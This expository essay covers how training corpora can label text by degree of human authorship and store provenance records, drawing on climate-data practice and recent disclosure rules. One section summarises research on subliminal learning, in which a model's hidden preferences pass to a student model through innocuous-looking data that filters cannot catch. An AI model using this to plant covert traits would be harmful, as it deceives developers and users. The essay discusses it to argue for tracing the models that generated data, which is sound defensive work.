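New Zealand's main temperature record combines data from seven places. In 2009, a group of climate sceptics argued that the raw readings showed hardly any warming and that the rest of the reported warming came from adjustments by the national climate institute, NIWA. One of the largest adjustments was for Wellington, where the station had moved in 1928 from near sea level to a hill more than 100 metres higher. The new site was cooler, so joining the two series without an adjustment would have hidden some warming.

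NIWA recalculated the adjustments in 2010, published its reasons for each one, and asked Australia's weather bureau to review the work. The estimated warming remained about 0.9 °C per century. A trust connected to the sceptics took NIWA to court and lost in 2012. The judge did not try to settle the experts' scientific disagreement. A court can decide whether an institution acted lawfully, but other scientists need the published reasons and the original readings to judge whether an adjustment is correct.

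### Where the comparison with text breaks down

The air at a given place and time has a temperature, whether or not anyone measured it well. Cowtan can therefore use neighbouring stations or better instruments to test whether adjusted data is closer to the truth than raw data. A corpus has no single correct text. If two villagers describe the same flood differently, neither account is a faulty measurement of the other, and rewriting both to agree would destroy part of what makes them useful. Someone can check the date of the flood, but not the right way to describe it. Homogenization, as a way of improving data, therefore has no good equivalent for human writing.

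The origin of a text is different, because there is usually a fact about who or what composed it, so a label, unlike a style, can be right or wrong. Developers can test their labels on documents with drafts or other independent evidence of authorship, much as Hausfather's team tested ship and buoy data against separate instruments. But a test of labels goes out of date faster, because some people who publish machine text try to make it look human, whereas weather stations aren't altered to fool an adjustment program.

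An adjustment to a temperature is also easier to undo than a model's edit to a text. If someone lowered every reading before 1928 by 0.8 °C and recorded the change, anyone can restore the originals by adding 0.8 °C. But a reader can't recover a memoir's original sentences from a note that a model "improved the style."

The reassuring results about climate data mostly concern averages. Russell and colleagues could match only 90 percent of CRU's stations but still reproduced the global curve, because nearby stations have similar trends and many errors cancel out. A corpus that keeps 90 percent of its human pages could have lost every page in a small language, and an average would hardly show it. The Arctic case is a better guide for corpora, because the program did the most harm where stations had few neighbours and conditions were unusual. Filters that remove unusual writing can cause the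 same kind of error.

Russell and colleagues could check CRU's work because other institutions held most of the same readings. Researchers could similarly check a text corpus built from public web archives if the developer published exactly which captures it used, but they could not check a private collection of licensed books or deleted forum posts. A small team also could not retrain a large language model in two days to find out whether its developer had described the data accurately. Outsiders would have to rely much more on records that the developer made at the time.

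## What counts as human-generated data?

An article that a journalist wrote and a chatbot polished mixes human and machine text, but researchers surveying the web have to classify it. Bestvater and colleagues looked for pages that a model had written or substantially edited, so their 10 percent figure can include such articles as well as pages that no person wrote. If nobody can say exactly where human writing ends, a sceptic may doubt that anyone can separate it from model output.

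### Software that records or corrects

An ordinary spell-checker compares each word with a dictionary and suggests the nearest match. The writer has already chosen the words, so few people would call the result machine text. But a writer who accepts every suggestion will lose any dialect words that are missing from the dictionary.

Transcribed speech is harder to classify, because the speakers chose the words but a model produced the text. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) report in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, gets about 5 percent of words wrong on common English test recordings. They also noticed that "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's transcripts around May 2020. They suspect that YouTube switched to a model that writes down such fillers, and doubt that speakers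 changed. They therefore transcribed all the podcasts in their study with one fixed model, much as Kalnay and colleagues froze their weather model to avoid false jumps in the climate record.

Scanned books raise a similar problem. Software built only to recognise printed or handwritten characters tends to misread their shapes, often producing non-words that a reader can spot. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) compares these errors with those of vision-language models, which combine image recognition with a language model and sometimes turn an unclear word into a plausible wrong one. Nobody will notice that kind of error without checking the page image.

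Transcription models may also correct the author's spelling. In a test on historical Uruguayan documents, *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found that one model changed the misspelling "avejas" to "abejas" (bees) but left another, "permamentes", unchanged. This transcript would mislead a historian of spelling, though it would be fine for someone interested only in what the document says.

### Sharing the writing with a model

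A language model asked to fix a text's grammar may change much more than the grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives and 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns. When the students revised their own essays, their use of both typically changed by less than 5 percent.

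One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. When asked only to correct the grammar, a Claude Haiku model removed "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

More capable models also change the style. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to improve 300 personal stories. An automatic comparison suggested that the meaning mostly survived, but all three models shifted all 13 measures of style in the same direction, for example by using longer words and fewer contractions and first-person pronouns. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third. One round of polishing can therefore make different people's prose more alike before anyone trains a model on it.

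The reverse case is a model's draft that a person rewrites. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had a model draft personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, from details supplied by 81 participants. When the participants edited the drafts to sound like themselves, the drafts moved toward their own style but were still closer to the model's writing than to what the same people wrote alone.

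The participants were often satisfied that the edited text represented them. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a review of research on mixed authorship, points out that editing can bring a text closer to its author even when the text still measures as machine-like. Whether the editing worked therefore depends on whether the goal was to represent the author or to make the text measure as human.

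How people use the model also matters. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Those who used it mainly for information or advice wrote essays similar to the ones written without it. Heavy users' essays were much more alike and about 69 percent more likely to take a neutral position.

Detectors handle mixed writing badly. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) reports that GLTR, an early detector, flagged 7 percent of purely human texts, but 41 percent after GPT-4o edited them with instructions to make "extremely minor" changes. The paper treats these flags as false positives, but some may be fair if GPT-4o changed more than the instructions suggested.

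A detector's score is also a poor measure of how much of a text a model wrote. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which a model edits human documents in successive rounds. The intermediate versions were often harder to detect than the originals or the heavily edited ones.

One reason may be that editing and generation leave different traces. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared about 45,000 human and generated texts with 273,420 edited ones. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning that it used different words more evenly. Editing made the vocabulary only slightly more varied and lowered the entropy, the opposite of the shift seen in generated text.

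### Machine text from before chatbots

A date before 2022 is good evidence that no chatbot wrote a page, but it doesn't prove that a person did. Suppose someone writes one sentence with blanks for a town's name, region and population, and a script fills it in from a table of 50,000 towns, creating a page for each. No language model was involved, so these pages can't pass on a model's errors, but they can take up a lot of space in a corpus. Keeping the table and one example page would preserve nearly everything in them.

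Machine translation is a more serious problem. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal et al., 2024) reports that translations, probably by machine, make up a large fraction of web content in languages with little text online. Many appear to be low-quality English pages translated in bulk. Much of this text presumably predates ChatGPT, so a corpus frozen in 2022 may be a poor record of human writing in these languages, even if it is a good one for English.

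A machine-translated article can carry a person's facts and arguments, but the software chooses the words and tends to use common ones. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) describes research in which systems translating "president" into French favoured the masculine "président" over the feminine "présidente". *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) summarises research showing that language models produce more varied translations than specialised systems do, but that the results are still clearly distinguishable from human writing.

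### Do people now write like chatbots?

Someone who writes without any help may still have spent years reading model output. Words that models favour have become more common. Bestvater and colleagues found that a group of such words, including "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled in frequency between early 2023 and early 2026 among web pages published since ChatGPT's release. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports a similar rise in news writing, but not for comparable words that models don't overuse.

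Written text can't show whether people have picked up words associated with chatbots or pasted them from one, so researchers have turned to unscripted speech. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared 22 million words from science and technology podcasts recorded before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with chatbots, 14 became more common and 6 less common. The overall rise was moderate but statistically significant, while synonyms of these words showed no clear change.

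Yakura and colleagues analysed 824,634 podcast episodes. They predicted how often each word would have appeared without ChatGPT, using other words that followed a similar pattern before its release. From 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44 percent more science and technology episodes than predicted. In the most recent months, it appeared in 15 percent fewer than predicted. The researchers suggest that people began to avoid the word once it was known as a sign of AI, and OpenAI's newer models also use it less. Other words ChatGPT favours, such as "boast" and "meticulous", have remained more common.

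Researchers ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. They had told the chatbot to use particular words, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 people noticed the pattern. This shows that a chatbot can influence someone's vocabulary, though the experiment measured the effect only minutes later, and people also pick up words from one another.

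Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language is no longer an "independent external anchor" that could protect later models from collapse. This is a fair warning about style, but it goes too far if it means that new human writing has lost its value. Someone who describes last week's excavation using words that models favor, such as "delve", is still reporting facts that were in no model's training data. The change in vocabulary is also limited. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that models have affected only certain words in scientific papers, with practically no effect in mathematics.

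### What separates an observation from a reanalysis?

Climate scientists have argued over a similar question. Many call reanalysis data "observations", while others warn that its values aren't real measurements because a weather model helps to compute them. In *Reanalyses and Observations*, Parker (2016) examines how the two are supposed to differ.

Parker, a philosopher, concludes that inference can't separate ordinary measurements from reanalysis data. People infer reanalysis values by calculation rather than reading them directly off instruments, but many ordinary measurements also involve inference. Wind carries some rain past a gauge, so an observer may correct the reading with an equation for how much the gauge misses. Humidity values can come from two thermometers, a barometer and a formula.

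Unlike ordinary measurements, a reanalysis also relies on forecasts. Parker accepts that this difference is real but argues that it matters only if it makes the results less accurate. An equation that links today's weather to yesterday's can be as accurate as one that links temperature and humidity at a single moment.

A reanalysis that fills gaps in the observations can still count as observational if the result is accurate enough. The global temperature maps that people call observational, including CRUTEM, have gaps too. Researchers estimate the missing values from nearby stations by assuming that temperature varies smoothly from place to place.

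Parker thinks the important difference is how well people understand the errors. A manufacturer can test a thermometer against a standard and tell buyers that it is accurate to within, say, 0.15 °C. Nobody can test a reanalysis against an equally reliable map of the whole atmosphere, and the observations used to produce the reanalysis can't provide an independent check. One reanalysis that publishes error ranges differed from thermometer records by somewhat more than the published ranges would explain, which suggests that at least one set of ranges was too narrow.

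Even this difference has exceptions. Some observations have no good error estimate, and reanalysis temperatures are probably quite accurate where many thermometers contribute. Parker therefore treats Kalnay and colleagues' classes, which run from A (mainly observed) to D (fixed), as a rule of thumb and would prefer information about each value.

Hoffman, Privé and Bourassa (2017) agree with almost all of this in *Comments on "Reanalyses and Observations"*, but object to treating all such data as the same kind of thing. They compare a measurement to a dinosaur fossil, a value derived from satellite readings to a museum skeleton with some reconstructed bones, and a reanalysis to a computer animation of the dinosaur.

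Their main concern is that a reanalysis represents broad averages, so it can miss small features. They cite studies in which reanalyses detected only about half of polar lows, which are small, hurricane-like storms. They also doubt that one published error figure can suit every user, because choosing a site for wind turbines and testing a climate model require different information about the wind.

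### How far does this apply to text?

Parker's argument works well for texts that software has processed. Software is involved in nearly all modern writing, so its involvement alone can't make a text non-human. A scanned book with page images and a measured error rate is better evidence of human writing than an anonymous forum post, even if a model transcribed the book. A corpus owner can therefore manage without a sharp line between human and non-human text, provided they know what usually goes wrong with each kind of text and how often.

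Hoffman and colleagues' point about small storms also applies to text edited by a model. A model that polishes 1,000 essays may preserve the main argument of almost every one while removing most of their dialect.

A transcript can be checked against its recording, and a polished essay against its draft, but an article that a model generated from a one-line prompt has no original to check it against.

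Parker's standard also leaves out whether data adds independent information, which matters for recursive training in addition to accuracy. When a forecast fills a gap in the observations, its value may be accurate enough for most purposes, but a new weather model trained on it would only learn to reproduce the old model's output. Likewise, a language model's article may be entirely correct but give the next model no information that the first didn't have.

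### Three definitions of human data

People who disagree about a hard case may be using different definitions. "Human" can mean that a person chose the words, that a person supplied the information, or that no language model's word probabilities shaped the text.

| Case | Who chose the words? | Who supplied the information? | Did a language model shape the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checked text | The writer | The writer | No |
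| Transcribed speech | The speaker | The speaker | Slightly, where the recording was unclear |
| Scanned book | The author | The author | Slightly, if a vision-language model read it |
| Essay polished by a model | Both | Mostly the writer | Yes |
| Model's draft rewritten by a person | Both | Either or both | Yes |
| Machine translation of a human article | The software | The original author | Yes |
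| Template page from before 2022 | The template's author | Usually a database | No |
| Prose by someone who reads a lot of model output | The writer | The writer | Only indirectly |

For model collapse, in the sense of losing rare content, the most important question is whether a model shaped the text. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, used a Llama model to measure the perplexity of human and synthetic documents. The human documents ranged from very predictable to a perplexity of over 100, while the synthetic ones mostly stayed below 14, so the synthetic collection lacked the most unusual documents.

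Polishing can have a similar effect even when a person supplied all the information. Suppose 1,000 essays contain a certain dialect word, and a model replaces it in 600 of them. The essays still have human authors, but the word now appears in only 400 of them, and a model trained on them will learn the lower frequency.

Light editing need not do this. Zhu and colleagues also tried resampling only tokens that a model gave a probability of at least 99 percent. This left unusual wording alone and usually put the same token back. For a linear regression like Gerstgrasser and colleagues', Zhu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error of twice the first model's, however many rounds of editing follow. This limit can't hold for any amount of editing, because changing every example in every round is the same as replacing the data. A more detailed version of the result assumes that the amount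 of editing shrinks from round to round.

For collecting rare facts, the source of the information matters more than who chose the words. A machine translation of a village history may contribute facts that no model has seen, although it is poor evidence of how people write. However, linguists and organisations that certify human authorship need to know who chose the words.

Text should count as human-generated if no model chose or replaced words in it. Indirect influence should not count as model involvement. If reading chatbot answers disqualified a writer, hardly any new writing would be human, and the definition would no longer help anyone sort a corpus. A linguist can use the text's date to judge whether chatbots could have influenced the writer.

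### A graded scale

*Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) sorts writing into four classes: human-written, lightly edited by a model, restructured with a model's help, and fully generated. This is a good start, but a corpus also needs a place for transcripts and translations. Five grades would cover all the hard cases:

| Grade | How the text came about | Hard cases |
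|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person chose the words, with spelling corrections at most | Spell-checked text; prose by someone who reads a lot of model output |
| 2 | Software recorded, lightly corrected or assembled a person's words | Transcribed speech; scanned books; template pages |
| 3 | A person and a model both chose many of the words | Polished essays; model drafts rewritten by a person |
| 4 | Software chose the words to convey an existing human text | Machine translations |
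| 5 | A model supplied both the words and the content | None of the eight; an article generated from a one-line prompt belongs here |

The grade depends on how the text was produced, so an answer that a paid crowd worker copied from a chatbot belongs in grade 5. An essay that a model polished belongs in grade 2 if the model corrected only a few words, and in grade 4 if it rewrote every sentence.

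Where both versions exist, Shan and colleagues' edit ratio can help to place an edited text:

$$r = \frac{\text{words inserted, deleted or substituted}}{\text{number of words in the longer version}}$$

If a model substitutes 24 words in a 300-word essay, $r$ is 0.08. An archive might put anything below 0.1 in grade 2, though any cut-off is arbitrary. The ratio also doesn't measure changes in meaning. Deleting a single "perhaps" from a 300-word essay gives an $r$ of about 0.003 but makes the student's claim much stronger.

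Without the original, someone has to estimate the grade. *MixDetect* (2026) presents a method for estimating model editing word by word, which would at least show users which passages to doubt. Such estimates should come with their own error rates, and an archive should keep them separate from grades based on drafts or other records.

Unclear boundaries between grades affect only the texts near them. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents, and graders can't agree whether 5,000 of them belong in grade 2 or 3. A developer can train one model with those 5,000 and one without, and the grades of the other 95,000 don't change. The sceptic would have a stronger case if most new writing ended up in grade 3, because even a perfectly labelled corpus would then contain little recent text in grades 1 and 2.

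## What should a corpus store and record about each document?

A grade for human involvement depends on evidence, which can change as detectors improve or when a publisher releases its drafts years later. A corpus owner can use new evidence only if they kept each document's earlier versions and a record of how each version became the next.

### Four levels of storage

Common Crawl already publishes the first two levels that a text corpus needs. Merity (2014), in *Navigating the WARC file format*, prints examples of both. A WARC file holds the captured pages. One example, from a radio station's website, contains everything the server sent, along with the web address, the time of capture to the second and a hash of the content. A WET file holds only the readable text, with a reference back to the capture it came from. A corpus adds two more levels:

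| Level | What it contains | What someone needs to rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| Captured page (WARC) | The server's response, unchanged | Nobody can rebuild it |
| Extracted text (WET) | The readable text of the page | The captured page and the extraction program |
| Labelled document | The text and a record of its origin | The extracted text, the evidence and the labelling rules |
| Training mixture | A list of documents, with their order and number of repeats | The labelled documents, the selection rules and any random seed |

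A mistake at one level affects all the later ones, so the owner must be able to redo the work from that level on. Suppose an extraction program discards every line of fewer than five words, which removes most menus but also many poems. An owner who kept the captures can fix the program, run it again, and then update the labels and the mixture. But if the owner kept only the extracted text, the poems are lost, much like the readings the Climatic Research Unit overwrote.

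Each level can also contain evidence that the next one lacks. Bestvater and colleagues collected both files for every page in their survey of the web. The detector needed only the text, but the publication dates were in the HTML, which WET files leave out.

Even the captured page may be incomplete. Common Crawl's crawler cut off some content at 1 MiB until March 2025 and at 5 MiB since then, according to its *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024). The record should mark truncated pages so that nobody mistakes a missing ending for the author's choice.

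To rebuild a level exactly, the owner also has to keep the version of each program that produced it. This may not be enough if a step used a model on somebody else's server. Greco and colleagues warn that such services can change, so the same instructions may later produce different text. The owner should therefore store transcripts, translations and detector scores as data instead of relying on regenerating them. The record should also name the model that actually ran. In Nvidia's software, a dataset's configuration refers to models by aliases such as "judge", which a user can later point to a different model without changing the prompts.

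The owner can test this by rebuilding 500 random documents from their captures and comparing the results with the stored versions. If 1 percent of the corpus can't be rebuilt, the sample has a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one such document.

### The fields of a record

Ten fields cover what a later user is likely to need:

| Field | What it holds | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
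| Content hash | A short code computed from the text | Reveals any change and finds exact copies |
| Capture date | When the crawler saved this copy | Identifies the crawl and the state of the page |
| Earliest proof of existence | The oldest reliable trace of the same text | Can rule out a chatbot as the author |
| Source | Web address, publisher and capture identifier | Lets users find the original and judge the publisher |
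| Human contribution | A grade from 1 (a person chose the words) to 5 (a model supplied everything) | Lets users select the text they need |
| Evidence | Drafts, logs, statements, watermarks, detector scores | Lets others check or revise the grade |
| Estimated error | The chance that the grade is wrong | Shows how much machine text may remain |
| Generating model and version | Every model that wrote, transcribed or translated any of it | Allows users to find all text from one model |
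| Processing steps | What people and programs did, in order | Makes the text rebuildable |
| Corpus version | The releases that contain this record | Shows what a given model was trained on |

A new corpus should compute a SHA-256 hash of each document, so anyone can check that a copy is identical. NOAA's repository lists one for the article in which Menne and colleagues describe their temperature dataset. The captures that Merity prints use an older hash, SHA-1, but a corpus should not rely on it alone, because researchers created two different files with the same SHA-1 in 2017.

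A document's capture date can be many years later than the earliest proof that it existed. A page captured in 2026 may carry an article that the Internet Archive saved in 2014. The older date counts only if the text is the same, since a site's owner can put new text at an old address. With a field for the earliest proof, Olmo 3's developers could have kept the newest copy of each page and still recorded the date of the oldest.

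When a document fails a filter, the owner should flag it and leave it in place, as NOAA does with suspect temperatures. The flag should include the reason, the date and the filter version. The law sometimes requires deletion, for example of illegal images or personal data. The owner can still record when and broadly why they removed the document, so that users at least know why they can no longer rebuild an old version of the corpus in full.

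Every field should also allow the value "unknown". Suppose that out of 1,000 documents, 600 have good evidence of human authorship, 150 have a named generating model, and 250 have no evidence either way. If a blank counts as human, the corpus appears to be 85 percent human, when the true share could be anywhere from 60 to 85 percent. The record should also distinguish "unknown" from "none" and "not yet checked", because an empty model field could mean any of the three.

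The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) already lets developers write "not known" for the collection dates of certain public datasets. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) recommends that developers say so explicitly when they have no information or a question doesn't apply.

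### One article, four versions

Imagine that a reporter for a small Galician newspaper dictates a story about a flood. A speech recognition model transcribes it, and an editor changes 14 of the 420 words, mostly to fix the transcription. Another model translates the story into English. The newspaper publishes the translation, and a crawler saves it. The newspaper later shares its production log, the recording and the Galician text with the owner of the corpus. The complete record for the English version might be:

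| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Content hash | SHA-256 of the English text, beginning 7c1e; separate hashes for the capture and the Galician text |
| Capture date | 14 June 2026, 09:12 UTC |
| Earliest proof of existence | 12 June 2026, in an Internet Archive capture with the same text |
| Source | The newspaper's web address and the identifier of the WARC record |
| Human contribution | Grade 4 (a translation of a human text) |
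| Evidence | Production log, recording and Galician text; scores from two detectors |
| Estimated error | 2 percent, because an audit of 200 of the newspaper's logs found 4 mistakes |
| Generating model and version | Whisper large-v3 (transcript); GPT-5.4, exact version unknown (translation) |
| Processing steps | Dictated, transcribed, edited by a person, translated, published, captured, extracted |
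| Corpus version | Added in 1.0; grade revised in 1.1 and 1.2 |

The Galician text gets its own record, with grade 2, because software only transcribed what the reporter said. The two records link to each other, so a linguist who finds the English page can go to the Galician text and check it against the recording.

### Revising a label

The corpus did not have the production log at first. When the owner added the English page to version 1.0, the only evidence was an older detector, which did not flag it. Suppose that this detector catches 70 percent of machine text and wrongly flags 5 percent of human text, and that models wrote half of all comparable articles. With $\pi$ for that share, $s$ for the detector's sensitivity and $f$ for its false-positive rate, the chance that an unflagged article is machine-written is

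$$\frac{(1-s)\,\pi}{(1-s)\,\pi+(1-f)(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.3\times 0.5}{0.3\times 0.5+0.95\times 0.5} = 0.24$$

A few months later, a better detector catches 95 percent of machine text and wrongly flags only 1 percent of human text. It flags the article. The chance that a person wrote a flagged article is now $0.005/0.48$, or about 1 percent.

| Corpus version | New evidence | Recorded grade | Chance that it is wrong |
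|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, July 2026 | Older detector did not flag it | 1 or 2 | 24% |
| 1.1, October 2026 | Newer detector flagged it | 3, 4 or 5 | 1% |
| 1.2, November 2026 | The newspaper's production log | 4 | 2% |

The detector could show only that a model had probably chosen the words. Distinguishing a translated human report from an invented one required the log. The estimated error is slightly higher in version 1.2 because a single grade is more specific than a range of three.

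Unless someone has tested the two detectors together, the owner should rely on the better one and keep both scores. The older detector's failure to flag the article would raise the 1 percent to about 3 percent if the detectors' mistakes were unrelated. But developers often train detectors on similar text, so the two may well make the same mistakes.

The record should contain the detector scores, not just whether each one crossed a threshold. Bestvater and colleagues counted pages that scored at least 0.2 because the results at that threshold most closely matched those of the commercial detector. Someone with the scores can choose a different threshold without running the detector again.

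A corpus should add new labels beside the old ones rather than overwrite them. The developer of a model trained on version 1.0, which labelled an article as human, may later want a list of every document whose grade has changed since. Each release also needs its own identifier, specific to the day if necessary, to avoid the confusion that O'Neill and colleagues found in NOAA's version 3.

### Why name the generating model?

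A corpus should record which model wrote each synthetic document. If a model turns out to have a particular fault, such as inventing court cases, a developer will want to find everything it wrote, and the label "synthetic" isn't enough for that. A less obvious reason to record the model is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them.

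Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. The student became much more likely to answer "owl" when asked for its favourite animal. In this experiment, the effect depended on the teacher and the student starting from the same base model.

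van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to actors, politicians and chess moves. With the Chinese model Qwen, a student trained on ordinary numbers named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that had been told to favour Trump named him in about 78 percent. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, from the French company Mistral. For some animals it even went the other way.

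Inspecting the data is an unreliable defence. The team trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher model's number lists from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer who can't find the trait in the text can still look up which model wrote the text, and be more careful if that model shares a base with the one they are about to train.

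Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, show that the training method strongly affects how much a student model picks up its teacher's preferences. They trained students on about 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student named "cat" 3 percent of the time when training could change all of its weights, and 87 percent of the time when training could change only a very small add-on called a rank-1 adapter. Adding unique examples strengthened the effect, but repeating the same examples did not have the same result.

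They also found weak transfer between models with different bases. A related effect, phantom transfer, crosses between models more readily. In that setup, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes any answer that seems to reveal the teacher's preference. Later research suggests that subtle hints survive the filter, and that people and models can often spot them.

A model can influence a student model without writing any of the student's training text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments where a judge model scored a student's answers during training. The student acquired the judge's preference in 18 of the 46 valid combinations of models, tasks and traits. Feng and colleagues also studied a method that uses a biased model only to select examples from an existing dataset, and the student could still acquire the bias. The record for a training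 mixture should therefore name the models that scored or filtered the documents, even if people wrote every document.

Testing a student for the teacher's known traits may not be enough either, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that similar traits can transfer too.

In all these experiments, researchers deliberately gave one model a preference and then fine-tuned another on a narrow set of data. The results don't show that scattered chatbot text in a web crawl has the same effect during pretraining. The case for naming the model is strongest for fine-tuning data, where one model often generates a whole dataset and the developer usually knows which one.

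### What developers record now

Some open corpora already have several of these fields. FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl, records each document's web address, crawl date and WARC file, so anyone can find the original capture. DenseOn's developers flag documents instead of deleting them. But neither practice establishes who or what wrote a page.

Other efforts describe whole datasets. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, has traced the sources, creators and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets, and found that hosting sites often omitted the licence or got it wrong. Croissant is a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets. *CroissantMiner* (2026) counts 30 fields in version 1.1 and reports that Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support the format. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required Croissant's responsible-AI fields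 with every dataset submitted in 2026. A Croissant description can define a "human contribution" column, but the corpus owner still has to fill it in for each document.

Canary strings, like those Anthropic adds to its published transcripts, mark individual documents. They work only if the publisher adds them and later copies keep them, and they usually mean "do not train on this" rather than "a model wrote this".

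Governments have also begun to require disclosure, mainly for the benefit of copyright holders and the public. Under the European template, developers must state whether they created synthetic data for training and, if so, which models generated it. They must name models that are on the market, but can simply describe others. This doesn't cover using AI to clean or enrich data, so developers might not have to report machine-written summaries attached to a corpus of human articles. They report the total size of their training data only in broad ranges, with a single range for all text corpora above 10 trillion tokens, and don't have to report how much of the data is synthetic.

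OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data, and mentions specialised internal and third-party models without naming them. This establishes part of the model's lineage but isn't enough to trace any particular document. The crawled data runs to about May 2026, but the summary doesn't estimate how much of it was machine-written, and the template doesn't call for an estimate.

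Compliance was poor at first. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although the duty to publish them had applied to new models since August 2025. They assessed five documents from other developers, though the one for Microsoft's Phi-4 may not have been meant as an official summary. Three of the five scored 100 percent for transparency about synthetic and other data, and the Phi-4 document scored 9 percent. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rule in August 2026.

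California's AB 2013 requires less disclosure. Under Civil Code section 3111, a developer must disclose whether it used synthetic data generation and may explain why, but it doesn't have to name the models. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers this in one sentence: "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identifies specific datasets in its California disclosure.

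Even this may be too much for some developers. xAI argues that the law compels speech and could expose trade secrets, while California regards the summaries as ordinary facts about a product. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), so the law remains in force. Trade secrets justify keeping some records private, but not going without records. A developer with a record for every document could produce either disclosure with a simple query.

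### Cost and false precision

Records take up little space compared with web pages. At one kilobyte each, records for the 2.2 billion pages in a monthly Common Crawl archive would need 2.2 terabytes, about half a percent of the archive's uncompressed size. A training mixture can be stored as a list of 32-byte hashes, one per document, which would take about 70 gigabytes for the same number of pages. Storing the pages takes far more space, but several corpora can share the same captures.

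Software can fill in most of the fields, including the hash, dates, source and processing steps. *Croissant Baker* (2026) describes a program that writes Croissant metadata from a folder of files. Its developers tested it on more than 140 datasets, one of them with 886 million rows, and its output agreed with reference descriptions 97 to 100 percent of the time. But no program can recover an unsaved draft or the name of a model that nobody wrote down. These details are easy to record when someone produces the text, but often impossible to find later.

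Judging human contribution is the expensive part. Most corpus owners couldn't afford to run a good commercial detector on every page of a monthly archive. They can instead leave most grades as "unknown", pay for better evidence on the documents they plan to use, and have people check a random sample.

The estimated error of 24 percent depends partly on a guess that models wrote half of all comparable articles. If the true share is between 35 and 65 percent, the estimated error is between about 15 and 37 percent. The record should give that range and the assumption behind it.

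The owner can also check the estimated error rates against drafts or logs for a random sample of documents. If 100 sampled documents each have an estimated error rate of 24 percent, about 24 of their grades should turn out to be wrong. If 45 are wrong, the estimates are too low, and the owner can correct them for the whole group. If the error rates were left out, many users would treat the grades as though they were always right.

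People may also copy the grade into another dataset without the error. Storing the two as a single value would make this less likely. In version 1.0, the entry for the flood story would then read "grades 1–2: 76 percent; grades 3–5: 24 percent".

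## How can human data be preserved and kept up to date?

An archive made before machine-generated text was common needs little filtering to remove model output. But it contains nothing about later events, so someone also has to collect new writing and show that people wrote it.

### What a date before 2022 proves

People who want to preserve old text often compare it to old steel. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after the first nuclear explosions in 1945 the air carried radioactive particles into the metal. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older steel, some of it from German warships sunk after the First World War. The programmer and artist Kyle McDonald made the comparison on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, according to *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media’s Most Valuable Asset* (2025).

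Welding rods containing thorium could contaminate even pre-war steel plate. Old text can also contain machine output, such as bulk machine translation. In 2019, the academic publisher Springer Nature released a book on lithium-ion batteries that software had compiled by summarising research papers.

The comparison with steel is misleading in other ways. The radioactivity of steel can be measured, but there is no reliable test for who wrote a text. Fallout has declined since the 1963 test ban, so new steel is now clean enough for most uses, while machine text is still becoming more common. Text also goes out of date, whereas old steel shields a detector as well as it ever did.

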